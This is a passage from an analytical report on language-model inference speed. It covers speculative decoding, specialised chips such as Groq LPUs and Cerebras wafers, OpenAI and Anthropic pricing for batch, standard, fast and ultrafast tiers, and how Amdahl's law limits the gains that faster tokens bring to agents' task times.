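The small model takes time too. If one of its passes takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, and it drafts k tokens at a time, the speedup is the number of tokens per large-model pass divided by 1 + kc. At c = 0.05, drafting five tokens at a time makes decoding 2.95 times as fast. Leviathan and colleagues got the best results with draft models about a hundredth of the large model's size, for which c was below 0.05. They measured speedups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model, and Chen and colleagues measured 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

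Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% between pairs of Llama models. At an 80% acceptance rate, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 writing the drafts, he estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version would run 66% faster at the same cost per token and the 405-billion-parameter version twice as fast.

The gain for the 70-billion-parameter model is small because its draft model is fairly slow. Erdil's simple formula gives top speeds of 966 tokens per second for the draft model and 234 for the large model, so drafting a token takes about a quarter as long as a pass of the large model. Drafting three or four tokens at a time is then best, and gives a speedup of 1.7 times. The gain also varies with the cost per token. In two setups that Erdil lists at about 51 cents per million tokens, speculative decoding raises the speed from 69 to 95 tokens per second, or 38%.

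Agents may not need a draft model for some of their work. Leviathan and colleagues suggest copying drafts from earlier text when the new text is likely to repeat it, as when a user asks for a small change to a function. A coding agent could do this when it rewrites a file with a few edits.

### When drafts are cheap

Speculative decoding uses the same idle arithmetic units as batching, so on a busy chip the draft tokens compete with other users' requests. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, 300 requests kept the arithmetic units busy at 47 tokens per second each. With five draft tokens, each request sends six tokens through every pass, so 50 requests keep the units busy. If the draft model took no time, each user would get 173 tokens per second, and the cost would rise from 4 cents per million tokens to 6.4 cents.

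That is 3.7 times the speed for 1.6 times the cost, an elasticity of less than 0.4. Splitting a model over more GPUs rarely increases speed at so low a cost.

Speculative decoding is an even better trade for agents with long histories, because the chip reads the KV cache once per pass, however many draft tokens it checks. For Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 tokens of context, reading the cache costs $6.06 per million tokens at one token per pass and $1.64 at 3.69 tokens per pass. The arithmetic units have plenty of spare capacity for checking drafts, so tokens become both faster and cheaper. However, the draft model also needs to keep track of the context, which offsets some of the saving.

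### Multi-token prediction and diffusion models

A large model can also write its own drafts. In multi-token prediction, developers train the model with small extra modules that predict tokens further ahead, and the model checks those predictions in its next pass. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3, which has one such module, accepted the extra token 85 to 90% of the time and ran 1.8 times as fast. At those rates, the formula for one draft gives 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, so the module adds very little time.

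Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks or random tokens and refine the whole block over several passes, instead of generating one token at a time. If a model finishes a block of 32 tokens in eight passes, it averages four tokens per pass. But it processes every token eight times, so it needs far more arithmetic per token than ordinary decoding does. Diffusion suits small batches better than large ones because small batches leave arithmetic units idle, and those units can do the extra work.

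In 2025 the startup Inception Labs reported 1,109 tokens per second on H100s for its diffusion model Mercury Coder Mini and 737 for the larger Mercury Coder Small. Google reported 1,479 for an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion. Inception's Mercury 2, released in 2026, generates about 1,000 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These speeds are several times what ordinary decoding achieves on GPUs, but the models compete with small, fast models rather than the leading ones. Diffusion also lacks speculative decoding's guarantee of unchanged quality, so a developer has to train a new model and show that it is as good as the one it replaces.

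### Chips that keep the model on the processor

A GPU stores a model in stacks of memory beside the processor. Some chips instead use SRAM, a much faster kind of memory that sits on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so these chips hold much less.

The Groq 3 LPU is an extreme case. It uses technology from the startup Groq, and Nvidia sells it in a rack of 256 chips called the Groq 3 LPX. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second. At that speed, it can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its own. But Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin, holds 288 gigabytes, 576 times as much as an LPU, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026).

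Large models need many of these chips. *Serving Intelligence*, a set of slides by Sankaralingam on the limits of inference, lists Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, at 965 gigabytes of memory for one user with a short context. That would take 1,930 LPUs, or nearly eight full racks, but only four Rubin GPUs. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve these numbers.

NVIDIA therefore pairs LPX with racks of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, which needs the large KV cache, while the LPUs run the experts and the other parts of each layer that use only the model's parameters. This keeps the cache out of the SRAM, but each token's intermediate results have to travel from GPU to LPU and back in every layer. In a model with 61 layers, such as DeepSeek-V3, that is 122 transfers per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, each transfer and the work that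 follows it would have to finish in about 8 microseconds.

The LPU's compiler keeps such delays short and predictable by scheduling each calculation and each transfer between LPUs in advance, so the chips don't have to coordinate while they run. NVIDIA also suggests a simpler arrangement for speculative decoding, in which LPUs run the small draft model and GPUs check its drafts.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, a disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of processors. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), the company's account of its work for OpenAI, gives 44 gigabytes of SRAM per wafer. Kimi K2 would need 22 wafers. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers, and a token's computation passes from one wafer to the next. Only one wafer at a time works on a request, so the operator needs at least 22 requests in progress to keep them all busy.

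### Speed records and the size of the model

The fastest published results come from small models. In a test by Artificial Analysis, LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second with Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 31B at 100,000 tokens of context. Cerebras came next at 882, according to Pixel Magazine. The comparison favours LPX because Nvidia supplied a private system not yet on sale, while its competitors' results came from services already open to customers, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*.

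At 8 bits per parameter, this model fits on 62 LPUs, a quarter of a rack. A model 30 times as large would need many more chips and more transfers between them, so the record is weak evidence of how fast LPX would run it. For premium service, NVIDIA projects a 2-trillion-parameter model running at about 400 tokens per second, with up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack at that speed. The GB200's curve for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller model, stops at 284 tokens per second, so the comparison is probably made near or beyond the older rack's limit. For agents that communicate with each other, NVIDIA is targeting up to 1,500 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026*.

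Cerebras has the clearest result for a leading model on specialised chips. Er reports up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 140 times as fast as people read non-fiction. The announcement doesn't give the model's size or the number of wafers. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports that the company claims 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B on its newest system, the CS-4.

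Taalas, a Canadian startup, builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. In February 2026 it reported 17,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on its first chip. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas compressed most parameters to 3 or 6 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. At 8 billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips. Each chip could run only its own part of that model, so the buyer would need new chips to change models. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, so such a chip has little time to pay for itself unless the customer keeps using an old model.

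| Hardware | Model storage per chip | Chips for a trillion parameters | Speed on a small model (tokens per second) | Speed on a leading model (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 22 | 882 (31 billion parameters, long context); 2,100 to 2,500 claimed (70 billion) | Up to 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 1,930 | 3,400 (31 billion, long context) | 400 projected (2 trillion) |
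| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion parameters | 125 | 17,000 (8 billion) | None |

### OpenAI's fastest tier runs on GPUs

OpenAI introduced its Ultrafast service in August 2026, running GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. Seven weeks later it launched Ultrafast for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026) says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Astra generates tokens up to eight times as fast in Ultrafast as in its standard mode.

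Harris credits software improvements, which OpenAI made partly with its own models. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, says Astra is good at writing kernels, the small programs that carry out each step of a computation on the chip. The announcement leaves out how many GPUs serve each request, how large the batches are and whether OpenAI uses speculative decoding. OpenAI probably uses several of the methods above, since smaller batches, more chips per model, drafts and better kernels can be combined.

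Better kernels could account for a good part of the gain. The fixed delays that limit Llama 3 70B in Erdil's full model are about 11 microseconds per step. They come from Nvidia's standard software and are not inherent to the chip. If custom kernels cut them to 2 microseconds, the speed limit they set would rise from 290 to about 1,560 tokens per second, not counting the time to read the model and send data.

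So a company doesn't need special chips to serve a leading model several times faster than its standard speed. GPUs are also more flexible, because OpenAI can move them between fast service, cheap service and training as demand changes, while wafers full of SRAM are good mainly for fast service. But GPUs may not be the cheapest way to reach a given speed. Harris, who works for Nvidia, gives no costs, and Nvidia sells LPX for speeds that its GPUs can't reach economically.

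### How fast established technology could go

*LIMINAL* (2025) estimates how far hardware could push serial speed. Like Erdil's model, it counts reading from memory, arithmetic and the delays between chips. It projects 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per second from current and coming technology, and estimates that 10,000 would require new algorithms. Sankaralingam, of Nvidia, concludes more optimistically from this work that established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second for one user, and that 50,000 or more would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

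The 5,000 figure is the best case in a table of models running on 128 GPUs with a fast network. The model is GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that uses only about 5 billion parameters per token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Top speed on 8 GPUs | Top speed on 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 43 billion | Does not fit | 2,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
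| Llama 3 70B | 68 billion | 381 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | 80 | 780 |

The slides give DeepSeek-V3 a far higher speed than the paper, which gave 52 tokens per second on 8 GPUs and 661 on 128. The paper's formula assumes that the chips read all of the model's parameters for every token. The slides' speed on 8 GPUs is ten times the paper's, about what one would expect if the chips read only the experts that a single request uses. That assumption is more realistic for one user.

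The most important assumption is the delay between chips. The paper's short-context speed for Llama 3 70B, about 2,060 tokens per second, allows 0.49 milliseconds per token. If each GPU reads about 4 terabytes a second, 128 of them need 0.14 milliseconds to read the model, which leaves about 0.35 milliseconds of delay, or 4 microseconds per layer. Erdil's full model has ten times as much delay, which is the main reason its top speed for Llama 3 70B is only 152 tokens per second. The two studies use fairly similar physics but differ on how much of today's delay engineers can remove.

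The estimates are also optimistic in other ways. *LIMINAL* reports an average error of 7.6% against existing hardware, but its speeds are 1.6 to 2.3 times too high when an appendix compares them with a more detailed simulation of an unnamed chip. In another check, an H100 took 736 microseconds to do a single multiplication instead of the predicted 146, largely because of inefficient software. Without speculative decoding, which the model leaves out, real systems would probably reach at most half the speeds in the table.

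Faster memory alone would not be enough to reach 50,000 tokens per second. *LIMINAL* finds that doubling or quadrupling memory bandwidth helps a lot, but beyond this the chips spend most of their time waiting for each other. At 50,000 tokens per second, a 61-layer model would have a third of a microsecond per layer, less than a message now takes to travel between two GPUs. The model would instead have to write many tokens in each pass, 19 at Kimi K2's 2,600 passes a second. Speculative decoding could achieve this only with an acceptance rate of about 95% and drafts of unlimited length that took no time to write.

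In the simulations, ordinary memory was also a better choice than SRAM for most services. With a small model and short contexts, designs that used only SRAM, including whole wafers, were the most efficient at very high speeds. At low speeds they were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the other designs, and they couldn't hold the caches for contexts of 128,000 tokens.

Running at top speed is expensive on any of this hardware. If GPUs cost $2 an hour, 128 of them serving Kimi K2 to one user at 2,600 tokens per second would produce tokens at $27 per million. The same GPUs could serve thousands of users at 42 tokens per second each, for 64 cents per million. Most of the extra cost comes from the last few percent of speed. Sankaralingam estimates that running 5 to 10% slower makes a system five times as efficient, which would bring the $27 down to about $5. For Llama 3 70B with short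 contexts, the paper reports a nearly thirtyfold gain in efficiency for a 7% loss of speed.

The saving comes from batching, because a system at its top speed serves only one request and uses 1% or less of its arithmetic capacity. Longer contexts reduce the saving because they require larger caches. For 32 users, Llama 3 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory at 4,000 tokens of context and 704 at 128,000. Kimi K2's caches are much smaller, so its memory requirement rises only from 970 to 1,103 gigabytes, and an operator using it to serve agents could probably keep more of the saving.

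## What providers charge for slow, standard and fast service

Providers sell the same model in a few service tiers, which differ in speed and price. Customers choose a tier, but not the batch size or the number of chips behind their requests.

### The tiers on sale in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic set their prices in almost the same steps. The table lists prices in dollars per million output tokens, from OpenAI's price list and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

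| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $20 | $40 | $80 | $120 until the end of February 2027, then $240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 | $300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 | Not offered |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 | Not offered |
| Price relative to standard | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 (3 for GPT-6.2 Astra until March) |

Input tokens cost less than output tokens, but their price changes by the same factor from tier to tier.

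With batch service, a customer submits a large set of requests and collects the answers later. OpenAI also sells some models at half price through its flex tier, which handles requests as they come in but responds more slowly. When OpenAI is short of capacity, it refuses flex requests and does not charge for them. For some newer models, it offers a 30% discount to customers who can wait up to two hours and a 40% discount to those who can wait up to eight.

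At both companies, fast mode runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers had access to this version, and OpenAI gave no price. The version for GPT-6 Astra runs at up to eight times the standard speed and has a public price.

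### Speeds in tokens per second

Providers mostly advertise multiples of a standard speed that they don't state, so the standard speed has to come from outside measurements. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second at its highest reasoning setting, but lists 45 for the same setting in another comparison. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second (750 divided by 14).

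| Model | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 54 | Up to 113 to 135 | Up to 360 to 430 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54 | Up to 134 | Up to 750 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | Up to 132 | Not offered |

Apart from the 750, the "up to" figures multiply the standard speed by the advertised factor.

Standard speeds have hardly changed since 2024, when Erdil used a round figure of 50 tokens per second for the speed users of leading models saw. Because that figure was not a measurement, it could hide a small change, but not a doubling. In between, speeds varied from model to model. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* lists 70 tokens per second for an OpenAI model from December 2025 that answers without reasoning first. In May 2026, spot checks in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to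 60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Over the same period, chips improved enough that providers could have doubled their standard speed and still cut costs. Instead, they seem to have used the better hardware for larger models, lower prices and more customers. Epoch AI, a research group, treats 35 tokens per second as a rough minimum for service to feel acceptable, and standard tiers run only a little faster. Even 35 tokens per second is more than six times as fast as people read non-fiction.

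### The price of speed

The elasticity used earlier for costs works for prices too. With two tiers to compare, it is

ln(price ratio) / ln(speed ratio).

The next table uses the advertised speeds.

| Tier | Price relative to standard | Speed relative to standard | Elasticity | Price of doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, February 2026 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast, launch discount | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
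| Claude Opus 4.8 fast | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 fast | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol fast | 2 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, at eight times the speed | 6 | 8 | 0.86 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, at six times the speed | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 times |

The second Ultrafast row allows for a user who gets about 300 tokens per second instead of the maximum.

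Fast service became much cheaper during 2026. When Anthropic launched fast mode, it set the price for Opus 4.6 at $150 per million output tokens, compared with $25 at standard speed (Willison, *Claude*, 2026). It halved the fast price for about the first nine days. Anthropic cut the fast price to $50 with Opus 4.8 and has charged twice the standard price for fast mode on each new model since.

OpenAI's premium for speed also fell. In April its coding tool Codex ran GPT-5.5 at 1.5 times the normal speed for 2.5 times the price, an elasticity of 2.3. By the end of July, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

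An elasticity below 1 means that the price per token rises by a smaller factor than the speed, so the price of a token multiplied by the time it takes falls as the speed goes up. A buyer who cared equally about a 1% lower price and a 1% shorter wait, the weighting behind the energy-delay product, would choose the fastest tier available. At the February price of Opus 4.6, the same buyer would have chosen standard service.

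Fast agents cost much more to run than standard ones. An agent generating GPT-6 Astra tokens nonstop at 50 per second would produce 180,000 an hour, for $9. On Ultrafast, at 400 per second, it would produce 1.44 million for $432, which is eight times the output for 48 times the money. A buyer whose work splits into independent parts can also finish sooner by running several standard agents in parallel, without paying a premium, so the fast tiers are mainly for work that has to happen in sequence.

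OpenAI's prices rise more steeply with speed from fast to Ultrafast than from standard to fast. The elasticity from standard to fast is 0.76. Ultrafast costs three times as much as fast for 3.2 times the speed, an elasticity of 0.94. GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception for now. If its Ultrafast tier is also eight times as fast as standard, the elasticity between those two tiers is 0.53 until the end of February and 0.86 from March.

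### Speeds that buyers actually get

These elasticities are lower limits, because they are based on maximum speeds. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a firmer number for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 99% guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second, and sets the same floor for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that floor is only 1.5 times the standard speed at twice the price, an elasticity of 1.7. Fast mode buyers could therefore be getting anything from good to rather poor value, depending on the speed they get.

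According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, GPT-6 Astra has no such guarantee. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many AI providers, has measured a median of 84 tokens per second for the fast tier on live traffic. That is 1.6 to 1.9 times the standard speeds from Artificial Analysis, well short of 2.5, and it gives an elasticity between 1.1 and 1.6. The comparison is rough because Vercel records whatever its customers send, while Artificial Analysis runs its own tests. Still, it suggests that the typical buyer of fast mode pays a price increase proportionally larger than the gain in speed. Ultrafast would have to run at least six times as fast as standard for its elasticity to be 1 or less.

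The speedup also applies to only part of a request. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says that the service increases output tokens per second but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token, yet the price of input doubles too. Suppose Fable 5.2 handles the median AgentX request, with 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and all the input is cached, at a standard-speed price of $0.20 per million tokens. The input then costs 1.8 cents and the output 1.7 cents. Fast mode doubles both, so about half of the surcharge is for input that the model doesn't process any sooner.

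Changing speed partway through a session can cost extra. Claude Code users who turned on fast mode mid-conversation had to pay a one-time charge for the whole context at the full uncached price, which came to 88 cents for 88,000 tokens with Opus 4.8.

### Why prices are a poor guide to costs

An elasticity of 0.76 looks too low compared with the hardware tests, where the elasticity of cost was about 1.5 for DeepSeek R1 between 45 and 97 tokens per second on a B300 server, and mostly higher for newer models at higher speeds. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better software than those tests used, and their models may be easier to speed up. But even if their costs rise as steeply as in the tests, their prices for fast service could be this low because standard service carries a profit margin.

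Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is about half of what it charges. If so, a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at standard speed sell for $50 and cost OpenAI $25. Ultrafast is eight times as fast and sells for $300, so it would break even at 12 times the standard cost, a cost elasticity of 1.2. Fast mode sells for $100 and would break even at four times the standard cost, an elasticity of 1.5. The cost elasticity could therefore be well above 1 even though the price elasticity is below 1.

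The same guess shows why a provider might limit fast service even when it makes money. Suppose a batch of standard tokens uses $1 of chip time and sells for $2, while the fast version uses $3 and sells for $4. The profit is $1 either way, but each dollar of chip time brings in $2 from standard service and only $1.33 from fast service. A company with spare chips should sell both, but one with none to spare gives up a third of its revenue on every chip it moves to fast service.

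Both companies limit access to fast service. Anthropic has a waitlist for fast mode on Opus 5 and sets separate usage limits for fast requests on every model. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that if a customer's traffic grows too quickly when the service is under strain, some requests may run at standard speed and price. OpenAI also said it would widen access to the GPT-5.6 Sol preview as capacity grew. When a provider limits access, its list price can stay below what the most eager buyers would pay.

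Some prices are also meant to steer customers. For a time, Anthropic charged $150 for fast mode on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but $50 on the newer Opus 4.8, with the same advertised speedup. Opus 4.8 may have been cheaper to run fast, but the threefold gap also gave customers a strong reason to switch to it. The half-price Ultrafast offer for GPT-6.2 Astra has a fixed end date, so it looks like an introductory discount.

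Some differences in cost don't affect prices at all. On most of its recent models, Anthropic charges the same per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, although long contexts cost far more to serve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, lists a surcharge for prompts above 272,000 tokens, which doubles the input price and raises the output price by half.

### A shortage of computing power

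What providers charge for speed in future depends partly on how scarce chips become. In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to gauge this scarcity by estimating how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It took the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that all of them served the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens per second per user. It then adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 of the InferenceX test runs.

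The answer varied 40-fold with the length of the input.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimated what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensely as reports describe at Apple and Meta. The result was 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Chips could easily meet this demand if requests were short, but perhaps not if they were as long as those of coding agents. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that providers process has been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year.

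The long-input figure is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that every request is a single exchange and that the chips must process all of its input from scratch. An agent reuses most of its earlier context from the cache. The growth in demand is also hard to interpret, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because total token counts mix small and large models and prices changed over the same period.

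Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's top model cost $30 per million output tokens in May and costs $40 now, but the current model is much better. Within each product line, prices have fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the same cut from Fable 5.1. The premium for speed also fell, though a worsening shortage should have raised it unless newer hardware made speed cheaper at the same time. The rationing of fast service fits Epoch AI's account better than the prices do.

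A chip shortage gives providers good reason to keep standard service near 50 tokens per second, because they earn the most from scarce chips by running large batches. But it also leaves fewer idle chips, and discounts for customers who can wait depend on those. Some chips will still be idle at times as long as demand follows the working day. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded use at other times, which suggests that it is short of chips only at some hours.

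### What is happening to the slow tiers

OpenAI is phasing out flex and won't add it to new models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the two-hour and eight-hour discounts instead. Its output costs $40 per million tokens for immediate service, $28 within two hours, $24 within eight hours, and $20 through batch.

OpenAI has given no reason for dropping flex, its half-price service that handles requests as they arrive. It may no longer have enough spare capacity during the day to offer this, although it still sells half-price batch service for the new models, which suggests that it has some spare capacity. It may also have found that customers prefer a service with a deadline to one that might refuse their requests.

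Customers save much less by waiting than they pay for extra speed. Waiting eight hours instead of two lowers the price by only 14%, an elasticity of 0.11. Slower generation saves nothing once batches are full, so a provider can save money on a patient customer mainly by choosing when to do the work. Most of that saving comes from the first few hours of flexibility.

Agents can't easily use these discounts because they send a new request after each tool call. An hour's delay per request would add about two days to a 50-step task. Flex suited agents better than batch does because it answered each request as capacity allowed. Anthropic offers no batch discount on its hosted agent service, on the grounds that sessions are interactive. The standard tier, at about 50 tokens per second, is therefore the cheapest practical option for most agents.

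## From token speed to the time a task takes

An agent on the fastest tier writes up to eight times as many tokens per second as one on the standard tier, but it rarely finishes a task eight times as fast because it also has to wait for programs to run, web pages to load and people to answer.

### Where an agent's time goes

Within each step, an agent's time goes on prefill (reading), decode (writing) and tool calls.

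Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) timed these parts in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* by running five agent designs on short tasks such as looking up facts, shopping on a mock website and solving maths problems. On average, the model took 69.4% of the elapsed time and the tools took 30.2%. The GPU spent 74.1% of its time on decode and 4.7% on prefill. The tools' share varied widely because a Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds, while a click on the mock website took about 20 milliseconds.

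*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model took an even larger share of the time on longer benchmark tasks. With Claude Code running two open models of about 30 billion parameters, the model took 71 to 98% of the time, and decode made up more than nine-tenths of the model's time.

Developers' everyday work differs from benchmark tasks. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers. Tools took 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final answer, and the model took 41.0% (the two overlap slightly). Real projects probably involve more long builds and test runs than benchmark tasks, which are self-contained.

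Typical requests and slow ones differ in ways these averages don't show. The median request took 38 seconds, and the medians for model time and tool time were 29 seconds and 0.3 seconds. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. A faster model would therefore make most requests much faster but would do little to shorten the few slow ones that account for most of the total time.

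The 41% is also somewhat too low as a measure of what a faster model could speed up. Claude Code starts a sub-agent through a tool call, so the sub-agent's writing counts as tool time. The time an agent spends waiting for its user to answer a question also counts as tool time.

Over whole sessions, agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for people to read, think or return. The share was still 64.3% when Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at an hour. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a day's records from a commercial coding agent. The median session was active for 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes.

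Chang and colleagues also tested ten kinds of agent themselves. In five of them, tools and other software took about as long as the model or longer. An agent operating a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the desktop, and one doing machine-learning research spent 90% running experiments.

### The wait before the first token

Faster decoding doesn't shorten the wait before each answer begins. Zhu and colleagues estimated this wait at 3.1 seconds per step in the Codex sessions. The median step produced 184 tokens, which took about 3 seconds to write at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. Decoding eight times as fast would cut such a step from 6.1 to 3.5 seconds, making the whole step only 1.8 times as fast.

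Epoch AI measured how the wait grows with the length of the input. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word answer with reasoning turned off, and timed the first token. Only about 2,000 tokens of each prompt could come from the cache. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the wait in seconds was roughly

0.6 + 11.6x + 10.4x²,

where x is the input in millions of tokens. The squared term reflects attention, in which each token looks back at all the earlier ones. The two Claude models fit a straight line about as well, which suggests that Anthropic uses a cheaper form of attention for long inputs. The table gives the wait according to Epoch AI's fitted curves.

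| Model | 50,000 tokens | 250,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 s | 4.1 s | 18 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 s | 7.3 s | 27 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 3.7 s | 11 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7 s | 7.1 s | 20 s |

Agents rarely wait this long, because most of their input is already in the cache. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and the median step added fewer than 900 new ones. An agent does have to wait the full time if the provider has deleted its cache. The service in Chang and colleagues' records did this after five minutes without use. An agent with 250,000 tokens of context would then take about 4 to 7 seconds to start again, which is short compared with the pause that caused the deletion.

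### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time allows. If the model takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose token generation takes 60% of a task. A model eight times as fast finishes the task 1 / (0.4 + 0.075) = 2.1 times sooner, and an infinitely fast one 2.5 times sooner. After the first eightfold speedup, generation takes only 16% of the remaining time, so another eightfold speedup would gain just 16% more.

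The next table applies the formula to the measured shares. It treats all of the model's time as decode, so the gains are slightly too high.

| Work | Model's share of the time | Model 2.5 times as fast | 8 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions, including waits for people | 3.3% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Machine-learning research | 10% at most | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Coding requests | 41% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
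| Short tasks at KAIST | 69% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Benchmark tasks with the least tool use | 98% | 2.4 | 7.0 | 50 |

Chang and colleagues tested the effect with an agent that searches the web and writes reports. They replaced the models that wrote and summarised with one that was 2.43 times as fast, and the total time for the same set of requests fell from 14.0 to 10.0 hours. Models had taken 49% of the original time, so the formula also predicts 10.0 hours. The exact match is partly luck, because total model time fell by a factor of only about 1.8, as a third model, which planned the searches, stayed the same. The rest of the work happened to take an hour less, which made up the difference.

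### Rebuilding tools for agents

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, reportedly said at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026 that infinitely fast models would make agents only two or three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that means the model takes half to two-thirds of a task's time, which is within the measured range. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, an account of the talk, omits the figure but gives his reasoning. Human programmers hardly notice a compiler's startup time, but the same delay adds up for a much faster agent.

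Dean concluded that programmers should redesign the tools, and said that this had already begun for coding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, he says that spreadsheets, image editors, chip-design software and databases were all made for humans and must now become much faster. Nvidia would profit from faster tools because it sells the chips that would run them, but the arithmetic supports him. If a task now spends 60% of its time on generation, making the model eight times as fast would make the whole task 2.1 times as fast. Making the tools four times as fast as well would raise that to 5.7 times.

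Some of these gains look easy to achieve. In the Codex sessions, about 19% of tool time went to things other than running the tool, such as starting it or waiting for permission. Chang and colleagues cut total search time by 19% by storing the results of repeated searches. Giving agents more processor cores also shortened their long computations.

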